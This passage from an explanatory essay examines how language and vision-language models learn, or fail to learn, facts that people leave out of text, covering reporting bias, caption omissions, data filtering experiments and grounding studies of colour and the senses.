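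The explanation is incomplete. Different training runs on the same function produced different vectors, and these also differed from the vector the team expected, which they calculated by comparing the model's activity on the real name and on the code name. The effect also depended on where the adapters were placed. With adapters throughout the network, the model gave almost no correct answers about the hidden cities and functions, but it did much better with one adapter in a well-chosen layer.

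If the hypothesis is right, the models in the Locations task recognised a familiar city under an unfamiliar name, which is easier than learning about something they have no concept of. The Neeruganti elders' methods for managing Bengaluru's lakes may not match anything a model has already learned, so identifying Paris is weak evidence that it could reconstruct them. But a model may be able to build an unfamiliar answer out of familiar parts. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could also learn functions such as *x* + 883, which probably appear much less often in ordinary training text than *x* + 1.

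Models have also had trouble matching examples to descriptions they were trained on. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample conversations. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then gave the model a conversation history containing one chatbot's typical replies and asked for its name. After German replies, GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin. It struggled to name the other two, and replies in Axolotl's style made it less likely to answer Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three names. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

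### Removing a topic before training

A more direct test is to remove a topic from the original training text and see whether the model can reconstruct it from the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with specialised biology that might help someone cause harm. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped documents containing two or more words or phrases from a list of specialist terms, which removed 8% to 9.5% of documents at each stage of training.

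The filtered models recovered very little of the removed knowledge. They scored no better than chance on one test in which they rated each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. They also answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so they mainly lacked the information rather than the ability to use it.

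Multiple-choice tests were harder to interpret. A higher score doesn't prove that a model has recovered missing facts, because a model can sometimes guess the answer without knowing the subject. On the original version of the team's four-option test, always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Even so, scores often went up when they trained filtered models on documents deliberately rewritten to be false. They suspected that these documents taught the models enough about the field to guess better.

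These results are compatible with the city experiment because Treutlein's team supplied thousands of hints, while O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents and preferred to remove too many rather than too few. Their filter would have removed even a paper that discussed the subject without stating any of the answers. If it had deleted only the sentences containing the answers, more hints would have remained, and the models might have recovered more.

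The experiment has two other limitations. Some of the test questions are about the results of particular experiments, which may not be possible to infer from the rest of biology. The models were also small, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original test. A much larger model might find traces that these missed. At this size, though, hundreds of billions of tokens about other subjects did not make up for the missing documents.

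Omissions in ordinary writing range between these two kinds of removal. People may leave out that a ball comes down, but they write a lot about balls, so the omission is like deleting one sentence and keeping the rest of the document. When a community passes on its knowledge only by word of mouth, the omission is more like O'Brien's filter, because the surrounding discussion is missing too. More text of the same kind is much more likely to help recover the fact about the ball than the community's knowledge.

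### LeCun's table

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*) that a language model, however powerful, would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. His reason was that no text explains this, because it is obvious to everyone. He said that babies learn this kind of background knowledge mostly by watching the world, and that people overrate language as a basis for intelligence.

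Chatbots now answer the table question easily, and they have also improved on other common-sense questions. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* tested a later version of GPT-3 on questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to expose an earlier model's mistakes. The later model correctly counted trophies on a table and cookies on plates. But when told that someone had left their keys at a pub and gone home, it still wrongly said the keys were in the person's purse. For each question, the author also tried a similar new one, to check that OpenAI hadn't just added Marcus's examples by hand.

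One explanation for the table example is that text contained more evidence of the fact than LeCun supposed. People rarely write that a cup moves with the table, but they describe waiters steadying glasses on a tray, boxes sliding off a lorry that brakes too hard, and magicians pulling a tablecloth out from under the plates. Physics textbooks also explain friction. Writers mostly mention the exceptions, as they do with green bananas, but they usually make clear that the tablecloth trick is a trick, so a reader can infer that plates normally move with the cloth.

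The other explanation is that people wrote the fact down afterwards. LeCun's interview is an example. A transcript is on the web, so any later crawl could include his explanation of what happens to the object. Collins and Thorne suspect that new human writing accounts for much of the apparent progress of language models. Developers also pay people to write and judge answers, and GPT-4 learned from images as well as text. An improvement between one model and the next could come from any of these sources.

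We can't tell which explanation is right from a correct answer today. Asking a fresh version of the question, as Astral Codex Ten did, makes a memorised reply less likely, but the model could still have learned the general point from recent writing. The clearest test would use a model trained only on text from before the interview, with no images and no specially written answers. If that model answered the table question correctly, the older text must have contained enough traces of the fact to infer it.

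The table was a poor example for LeCun's purpose because it involves a general rule that affects many sentences. Learning such rules helps a model predict text, even if nobody states them. His broader claim about the limits of text, which he also makes in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, doesn't depend on this example.

### When traces are enough

A model needs more hints when each one is weak. In the Coins task, even an ideal reasoner would need about 122 flips to tell a 70% bias from an 80% bias with 90% confidence. Unlike those flips, hints in text are often not independent. For example, several witnesses may have all read the same newspaper.

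The hints also have to be connected by something the model knows or can learn. Thousands of distances identify Paris because they all have to fit the same globe. A stadium's capacity and its number of empty seats reveal the attendance because arithmetic links them. Without such a connection, a model can collect many true statements about a place or an event and still be unable to infer the missing fact.

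Finally, the model has to be able to combine what it has learned. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) asked GPT-4 to pick the odd one out from an aardvark, a branch and an electrical outlet. GPT-4 described the aardvark as an animal and the branch as a natural object, but failed to group them as living things and chose the aardvark. In the Functions task, GPT-3.5 could describe many functions separately, but beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one after another.

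## Facts too obvious to write down

People rarely write down that a cup moves with the table it stands on, because readers already know it. A model may still infer this fact from other sentences. But because people tend to leave out ordinary things, unusual things look more common in text than they are, and a model trained on text can learn that distortion.

### How to measure reporting bias

The mention rate of a kind of event is the number of times people mention it divided by the number of times it happens. Reporting bias is any difference in mention rate between kinds of events.

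In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with how often phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around that year. Dividing mentions by crashes gives rough mention rates.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
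| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the web text also covers other years, other countries and fiction. But motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled, and a reader who judged danger by the number of mentions would think planes crash more often.

The paper's best-known comparison is between murder and breathing. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times in the web text and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings breathing up to only 1.9 million. People also wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". These counts mattered because many programs at the time learned general knowledge by counting statements. One of them, Knext, extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times.

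### Grice's maxims

Gordon and Van Durme trace much of this to a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The maxim of quality is to say only what the speaker has evidence for, and the maxim of relevance is to keep to the point. The maxim of manner, as listed in Rudinger's (2017) lecture slides, is to be brief and orderly and to avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

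Obvious facts go unstated mostly because of Grice's maxim of Quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. "I paid for the book" doesn't need "and then I owned it", because the listener can assume that. Stating the obvious can even mislead. Someone who hears about "a man with two legs" will wonder why the speaker mentioned the legs, and may conclude that most men in the story have fewer.

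People also leave out facts that their listeners don't care about. A report on a forest fire gives the number of houses destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed, although neither figure is obvious. A scratch on someone's left arm is unusual, but too trivial to mention. How often people mention a fact therefore doesn't depend only on how rare it is, and reporting habits differ between a newspaper's sports pages and an encyclopedia. This makes it hard to correct for reporting bias with a single rule, such as the assumption about unusual colours needed for the banana example.

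The same maxims also leave traces of the unstated facts, because speakers rely on what they don't say. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme proposed collecting sentences like these to learn what normally happens.

### Small language models made it worse, larger ones better

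Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated these comparisons with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are now-outdated language models. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, then measured how far the models' probabilities were from these estimates using KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 2.94 for raw word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were further from these estimates than simple counting was.

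The models estimated the frequency of some common actions, such as blinking and eating, better than counting mentions in text did. But they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did. When the researchers asked the largest GPT-2 what happened after a man turned on the faucet, one continuation described his blood spraying everywhere. The researchers also tried to help models predict outcomes by using sentences of the "but it didn't break" kind, which contain traces of what people normally expect. The models couldn't use these traces, and accuracy usually fell, partly because the word "not" had little effect on their predictions.

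Larger models could recover such facts, at least for colour. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) had found that small models exaggerated the reporting bias for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues gave the same test to larger models trained only on text in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). For these objects, choosing the colour that appears most often next to the object's name in books gave the right answer 44% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 20% and the largest 82%. Google's PaLM rose from 53% with 8 billion parameters to 81% with 540 billion.

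Models of different sizes within a family generally learn from the same text, so these gains came mainly from making the model larger. The largest models also agreed less with the word counts than some smaller ones did, which suggests they were no longer copying the most common phrase. The test doesn't show exactly what these models used instead. The researchers counted only colours right next to the object's name, and a longer passage might state the typical colour outright.

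*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that language models were good at recognising impossible events but worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It suggests that this related weakness may have lasted longer because people write a lot about unlikely events and almost nothing about impossible ones.

Recent models have a different problem with unstated facts, which they may know but fail to apply. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems in which some obvious requirement makes the plan impossible, and added distracting details and calculations. The title suggests an example, since a person who walks to a car wash has left the car at home. All 12 models often missed the requirement, and they missed it more often as the distractions increased. A short addition to the prompt largely fixed this, so the models already had the knowledge,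 and more text about cars would not be the obvious remedy. Newer models also don't always score higher on common sense. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), GPT-5 scored below an earlier version of GPT-4 on every type of statement.

### Four things that captions rarely express

Captions add another difficulty, because a model trained on them has to connect words to pictures. Kamath and colleagues used Grice's maxims to predict four kinds of information that caption writers would leave out.

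- **Spatial relations.** "A cat left of a dog" suggests that the positions matter, and it's unclear whose left the writer means. Most people would write "a cat and a dog".
- **Counts.** "Six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats" and rarely tells readers anything they want to know.
- **Negation.** Nobody looking at a cat and a dog would write that there are no parrots.
- **Time.** What happened before or after the picture is either obvious or unknown to the writer.

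The team then searched LAION-2B, a collection of roughly two billion images and captions from the web, for keywords such as "left of", "seven", "not" and "before". Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so the researchers checked samples of 100 by hand to estimate how many captions used the keywords to describe something visible in the picture. The share was 0.1% for spatial relations, 0.2% for time, 0.1% for negation and 1.7% for counting. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of the captions.

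These shares are small, but even 0.1% of two billion captions is two million, far more examples than a child hears before learning "left" and "right". The photographs are in the training data too, so the number of people in each picture hasn't been lost. The model mostly lacks examples that connect what the picture shows to the right words, and training does little to make it learn from the ones it gets.

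### Thirty-two models at different scales

To see whether scale would make up for this, the team tested 32 OpenCLIP models. These are *contrastive* models, which learn by matching each image in a batch to its own caption. They came in five sizes. Each had trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion image-caption pairs and had processed between 3 billion and 34 billion examples, counting repeats.

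Each test question showed a photo and asked for the caption that fitted it best. The table compares one of the smaller models with one of the larger ones and gives the trend across all 32.

| Skill | Smaller model (ViT-B/32) | Larger model (ViT-H/14) | Guessing | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25% | None |
| Temporal | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50% | None |
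| Negation | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25% | Very slight gain |
| Counting | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% | Slow gain |

Pairs of expert annotators got every question right. The same kind of scaling steeply reduces errors on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a picture. Kamath and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy on counting would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. The error rate on negation stayed near 87%, and they call the amount of computing power needed intractable.

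The models did worse than guessing on negation because they ignored the word "not". Each question offered four negated captions, three of which were wrong because they named a property the object had. A model that ignores "not" picks one of those three. A model that got better at recognising properties would therefore get worse at this test until it learned what "not" means.

Contrastive training makes it easy for a model to ignore such words. If a batch contains one picture of cats and thousands of other pictures, "six cats" and "cats" lead to the same match. Rarity is therefore only part of the explanation. The team adds that some words are harder to learn from a given number of examples. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, but the time before a football match looks nothing like the time before an exam. The team therefore set colour aside, so its results don't contradict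 those of Liu and colleagues.

Counting was the most common of the four skills in LAION and the only one that clearly improved. That fits the theory, but four skills are a small sample. The counting test also used images from LAION, which the models may have seen in training.

The team also tested a model trained partly on web captions translated into English, to see whether people who write in other languages mention what English speakers omit. It scored lower than the ordinary model on spatial questions (27.4%), time (51.5%) and counting (23.3%). Its negation score rose from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below guessing. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out the same things. One model is weak evidence for that, and differences between the two training sets might explain some of the drop. But the result doesn't support the hope that adding more languages would fill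 the gaps.

### Asking for what people leave out

If writers omit counts because nobody asked for them, asking should lead writers to include them more often. The team paid people to caption 100 photographs from COCO under one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets, and they wrote the fourth to request all four kinds of information. They counted how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

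| What the caption expresses | New instructions | COCO's | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence (negation) | 52 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Before or after (time) | 44 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of objects | 39 | 23 | 38 | 43 |
| Position | 14 | 8 | 17 | 21 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions include requests for counts and positions, and writers supplied more of both. There was no similar increase in negation or time, so a developer has to know what is missing before asking for it. Asking for longer captions wasn't enough. When writers had to use at least 50 words, the share of captions with spatial relations and counts roughly doubled compared with the ordinary COCO instructions, but none of the 50 captions mentioned time or what was absent.

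The result is good evidence that the filter here is social. If people found negation or time hard to put into words, new instructions would not have produced so much of either. But writers can't see what happened after a photo was taken, so some of the new temporal captions must be guesses based on what usually happens. These guesses may still be useful, since they express expectations that people normally leave unsaid.

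Producing captions is easier than showing that they improve a model. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a full training set, so they ran a smaller test with LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions produced with their instructions. Its accuracy on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples, 6.9% of which involved counting.

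With the extra counting data, the model got about 19 more of the 507 test images right, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. A score near 50% on a test of this length has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so luck could account for part of the difference. The model was still 46 points below people. The counting examples also came from TallyQA, an existing set of questions about numbers of objects, not from captions written under the new instructions. The experiment shows that this kind of model can learn to count somewhat better from suitable data, but it doesn't show that new instructions would close the gap.

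### When models write the captions

Developers increasingly use models to write captions, which costs less than paying people. The models learned from human writing, so they can reproduce its omissions, and they also add errors. In COCO, which people wrote, 10.8% of captions contain a counting keyword and 10.4% truly count something. In the LLaVA-1.5 training data, much of which GPT-4 wrote, the figures are 12.4% and 6.0%. Many of the false matches were wrong counts or "left of" where "right of" was correct. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since models that count badly write bad examples of counting for the next model.

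Instructions to a captioning model can also filter out information. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) describes using a model to write new captions for a billion images, with prompts to leave out anything it couldn't make out with certainty. This is a sensible precaution against false captions, but a model following it should omit the number of people in a picture if it can't determine whether there are eight or nine.

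Negation is especially difficult because almost everything is absent from any given picture. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, therefore asked only for absences that matter to safety, such as a missing guard on an angle grinder. GPT-4o listed what was missing, other models turned the lists into captions, and people checked the results. The resulting dataset has 12,118 images. The team also found that common methods of scoring captions handle negation poorly. Some count the words that two captions share, so adding "not" reverses the meaning but barely changes the score. A developer who used such a score to select training captions could miss errors that reverse a caption's meaning.

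### Can scale overcome it after all?

Kamath and colleagues claim in their paper's title that scale can't overcome the problem, but their own results for other models make that less certain. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on spatial questions, 97.0% on time and 88.2% on counting, though only 64.7% on negation. GPT-4o scored 91.5% on spatial questions and 22.2% on negation, which is slightly below chance. The developers haven't published the training data, so these scores could reflect size, purpose-made examples, better training methods or a mixture.

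Model size alone probably doesn't explain the spatial scores. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, reached 98.3%, while LLaVA-1.5, with 13 billion, reached 61.7%. Something in Qwen2-VL's data or training made the difference. But the paper's own results show that scale can help with spatial relations, since the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored only 37.6%.

The 32 models in the scaling test also belong to one contrastive family. A model that writes captions word by word can't leave out the number as easily, because training corrects it on every word. The researchers acknowledge that their curves might not hold at much larger scales.

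Negation shows how that could happen. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 7,379 questions such as "Who did not write this book?", each with two possible answers. In some model families, accuracy fell as models grew, then rose again in the largest. Their explanation is that small models ignore "not" and answer the original question. As models get better at the original questions, they get more of the negated ones wrong, until they are capable enough to take "not" into account. Extrapolating from the falling part of the curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline in the largest models.

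Even so, the best of the 20 models scored 72.7% on the negated questions and 92.2% on the originals. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shortage of examples may be the cause, since only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain "not". *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves the cause open and lists limits in how models process the word "not" as another possibility.

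### Scores in 2026

Some of these tasks are still hard for newer models. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested counting in nine models. *Sophon* (2026), *StateSight* (2026) and *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tested spatial reasoning, each with its own questions, so their scores aren't comparable with one another or with those of the older tests.

| Test | Scores |
|---|---|
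| Counting 2–10 objects in photos (Jia and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%, Claude Sonnet 5 74%, GPT-5 mini 67% |
| Counting 8–80 objects in photos (Jia and colleagues) | Gemini 3.7 Flash 52%, Claude Sonnet 5 24%, GPT-5 mini 12% |
| Spatial categories and comparisons (*Sophon*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%, GPT-5.4 81%, Claude Opus 4.6 77% |
| Reconstructing a spatial arrangement, three tasks (*StateSight*) | GPT-5.5 59%, 33% and 28%; Claude Sonnet 5 53%, 19% and 7% |
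| Broad spatial test (*Show, Don't Tell*) | GPT-5.4 61%, people 88% |

On negation, Jiang and colleagues report that current models still struggle to describe which safety features a scene lacks.

Counting scores vary widely between models. With plain black dots on a white background, Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed at least 80% accurate up to about 150 dots, and Grok 4.20 only up to three. Newer models don't always count better. In *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026), GPT-5.2 made larger counting errors than GPT-5.

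Comparisons within a model family suggest that larger models do better, but modestly and unevenly. In *Sophon*, Qwen-VL's average accuracy was 51.1% with 7 billion parameters and 54.7% with 32 billion. In tests by Jia and colleagues, moving from Qwen3-VL-8B to Qwen3-VL-32B raised accuracy by 3 points on photos with few objects and by 14 on crowded ones.

Training on purpose-made data probably helps too. According to *SITUATE* (2026), Qwen3-VL's developers trained it heavily on answers that list the objects before counting them. Because those answers are elicited data, even the gains within this model family can't be credited to size and ordinary captions alone.

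Some gains need no new training data. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on spatial questions with its reasoning mode off and then on, and accuracy rose from 61.3% to 95.3%. With reasoning off, the model did worse on pictures that broke the usual rules of perspective, and turning reasoning on halved that difference. Much of the necessary knowledge must already have been in the model. Models may have a similar problem with counting. Jia and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal representation of an image can contain the right number even when its answer is wrong. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for the stage at which counting fails: recognising the objects, representing how many there are, or stating the number.

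Nobody outside the companies can therefore tell from published scores alone how much of the improvement since OpenCLIP came from scale and how much from deliberately collected data. Separating the two would require training pairs of models at several sizes, with the models in each pair differing only in their captions. If the gap within each pair shrank as the models grew, scale would be making up for the omissions. The fine-tuning experiment by Kamath and colleagues compared one such pair, at a single size and with 26,000 examples.

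## What words convey about sight, touch and smell

Caption writers can count the people in a photograph if asked, but a writer who tries to describe a colour, texture or smell may fail to convey it. How much text can teach about these qualities depends on what the reader is supposed to know afterwards.

### Three things to know about a colour

Someone who knows about orange may know facts about appearance, for example that carrots and traffic cones are orange. They may know how colours resemble one another, for example that orange is nearer to red than to blue. They may also be able to recognise orange, which means they can pick the orange card out of a pile.

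Text can state the facts, although writers often skip the ordinary ones. It can also convey the resemblances, since people write "reddish orange" and almost never "bluish orange". Recognition requires a link between the word and the light that reaches an eye or a camera, and a model that receives only text doesn't receive that light. Web designers' colour codes come close to providing the link, because they list amounts of red, green and blue light and a model could learn which codes people call orange, but a device still has to turn the light into a code.

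Recognition is also possible without factual knowledge. A paint shop's colour sensor can tell orange from red but has no information about carrots. Presumably it has no experiences either, so whether a language model has experiences is a separate question from what information it holds. Only the information matters for whether more data can recover what text leaves out.

### The octopus on the telegraph cable

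The best-known argument that text is not enough to learn meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between the form of language, which is the marks or sounds people can observe, and what speakers intend to communicate. These intentions, they add, are about something outside language, such as a window that a speaker wants someone to open. They conclude that a model trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, because it receives only the form. They compare this to an example from Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

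"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph. An octopus that is brilliant at statistics but can't see either island taps the undersea cable. Over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B.

The octopus can manage small talk, because a friendly reply doesn't need to be about anything in particular. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, and can only send the sort of praise that B used to send. When a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't suggest anything. Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

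Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, which shows that the bear was a poor choice of test. It doesn't refute the argument, because most of them have also learned from images and from people's ratings of their answers, and they have read many accounts of bear attacks and spear-making, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller predict that a model trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This is hard to check, because anyone can say that a test the model passes wasn't sensitive enough. They make a much firmer prediction about recognition, which is that if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it couldn't tell which was which.

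### Two replies

One reply is that the people who wrote the text had seen the world, so their writing contains information about it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept this but say that it avoids the problem without solving it. In their framework, a person who wants to know the colour of some snow can read what others have written or go and look. A model can only use the writing, so its correct answer depends on somebody else having looked.

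A model may be able to recover sensory information from text without having the senses itself. Someone who has never smelled anything can still learn from letters to a newspaper that the town's tannery stinks. But the model then depends on what other people noticed and chose to write down, so the same filter still applies.

The other reply is that the relations between words limit what the words could refer to. The octopus might learn from the messages that coconuts are hard and hairy and that mangoes are smooth and soft. If it could also connect "hard" and "soft" with things it had touched, it could tell the two fruits apart the first time it met them. A few links to the world could therefore let it work out what many other words refer to.

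Without any such link, several ways of matching words to things may fit the text equally well, just as three different worlds fitted the banana captions. If colours were evenly spaced around a circle, someone could shift every colour name a quarter of the way round, and every statement about which colours resemble each other would still be true. Real colours are less regular. A strong yellow is lighter than a strong blue, and people call a darkened yellow "olive" or "brown" but still call a darkened blue "blue". Each irregularity that people write about rules out some of the wrong matches.

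Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied a simplified version of this question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They considered a learner that reads computer code but never runs it. Code sometimes contains assertions that two expressions have the same value, such as 2 + 3 and 5. The learner can query whether any two expressions are equal.

If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in arithmetic, the learner can work out a representation that treats two expressions as equal exactly when their values are equal. If values depend on context, as when *x* stands for different numbers in different places, there are languages for which no program can do this. Ordinary speech has many context-dependent expressions, such as "here", "my brother" and "the red one". The theorem concerns guaranteed success on every language of a certain type,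 so it doesn't show that language models fail in practice. Even a successful learner learns only which expressions have the same value, not what they refer to in the world.

### What text-only models learn about colour

Experiments on colour support both replies. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a standard colour map, where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They compared these distances with the distances between colour words in the internal representations of language models trained only on text. The two sets corresponded significantly, so the models had learned part of the structure of colour from how people use the words. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, partly because of differences in how people use the words in sentences.

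Facts about particular objects were harder for small models. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik and colleagues asked people about the colours of 521 common objects. Models trained on images as well as text matched people's answers better than text-only models did. Much larger text-only models later got most of the typical colours right.

Models may learn the resemblances sooner because knowing them, like knowing other general rules, helps to predict more sentences than knowing the colour of any one object does. None of these experiments tested recognition, since the models could not take a colour as input.

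### What people born blind know about appearance

People blind from birth offer a human test of how much words can convey about sight, though an inexact one, because they can also touch things, hear them and ask questions. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research as showing that people born with limited vision can represent colour concepts much as sighted people do.

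In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour.

This is surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people had mainly memorised descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. The researchers concluded that blind people had inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, bats are mammals, so they probably have fur, but they fly, so they are probably shaped like birds. Colour is harder to infer this way, since little else about an elephant suggests that it is grey.

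A later study by Kim and colleagues, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found that words had similarly conveyed general rules about colour to blind participants better than they had conveyed the colours of individual things. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups reasoned that two bananas, or two stop signs, probably share a colour, while two cars may not.

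More text can help a language model with arbitrary facts, such as the colour of elephants, because someone has written them down. It helps much less with an object whose colour nobody has mentioned and can't be predicted from a rule.

People, too, can know a shape through one sense and fail to recognize it through another. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Held and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after surgery had given them sight. The participants could match objects by touch alone or by sight alone. When they felt an object and then had to pick it out by sight, they did little better than guessing, but they improved within days. This is only an analogy, because they had learned about shapes through touch, not language. It suggests that a rich knowledge of shapes isn't enough to recognize them through a new sense, but that a little experience with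 both senses can quickly connect the two.

### Ratings of touch, smell and movement

Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of senses. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the ratings with those of several thousand people. Seven scales, such as how pleasant a word is, did not directly concern the senses or the body. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to by seeing, hearing, touching, tasting or smelling it, or by sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it through actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or feet.

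People don't fully agree on such ratings, so the researchers judged models against the level of agreement between people. The table shows the number of scales on which a model agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
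| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Another comparison used all the scales of one type together to test whether each model treated the same words as similar that people did. The two OpenAI models matched people best on the non-sensory scales, less well on the sensory scales and worst on the movement scales. Google's two models did about equally badly on the sensory and movement scales.

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, reports that the correlation with people's ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. The later version found that GPT-4 improved most on the scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement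 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

This makes it likely that images helped, but the companies changed other things at the same time. GPT-4 also matched people's level of agreement on taste, which photographs don't convey, but fell short on smell and hearing. Something besides images, perhaps more text or a larger model, must have improved its taste ratings.

The researchers suggest that results on movement may be poor because people write about it less, or because understanding it depends more on having a body. Asking people to describe their movements would help in the first case but might not in the second, where the problem would be closer to that of bodily skill. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. They also test knowledge about words rather than recognition, so a model may correctly rate "rose" high for smell and still have no way to tell a rose from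 a lily by scent.

These four models are old. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared 21 newer ones with people, using mostly abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including ones for the senses, movement, emotion and social life. Larger models did better, but the best model's average correlation with people was about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people.

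In another experiment, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and bodily experience, inner states and emotions, social life, and word associations, then checked whether people and models gave the same types of answer to the same words. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. Models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

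The difference in language may explain some of this gap, since people responded to German words and the models answered in English. But a second listing experiment with different words gave a similar result (0.33 against 0.91). The models therefore seem to contain much of the information about how people relate words to experience, but to use it only when asked directly and not, as people do, when answering freely. Larger models did better only when asked directly, so increasing a model's size may improve its information about experience without making it more likely to use that information.

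### When a model expects four legs

Images give a model information that no writer has filtered, but the model may still answer from what it has learned to expect. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed one detail in pictures of familiar things and asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) to count or, in some cases, to compare lines and shapes.

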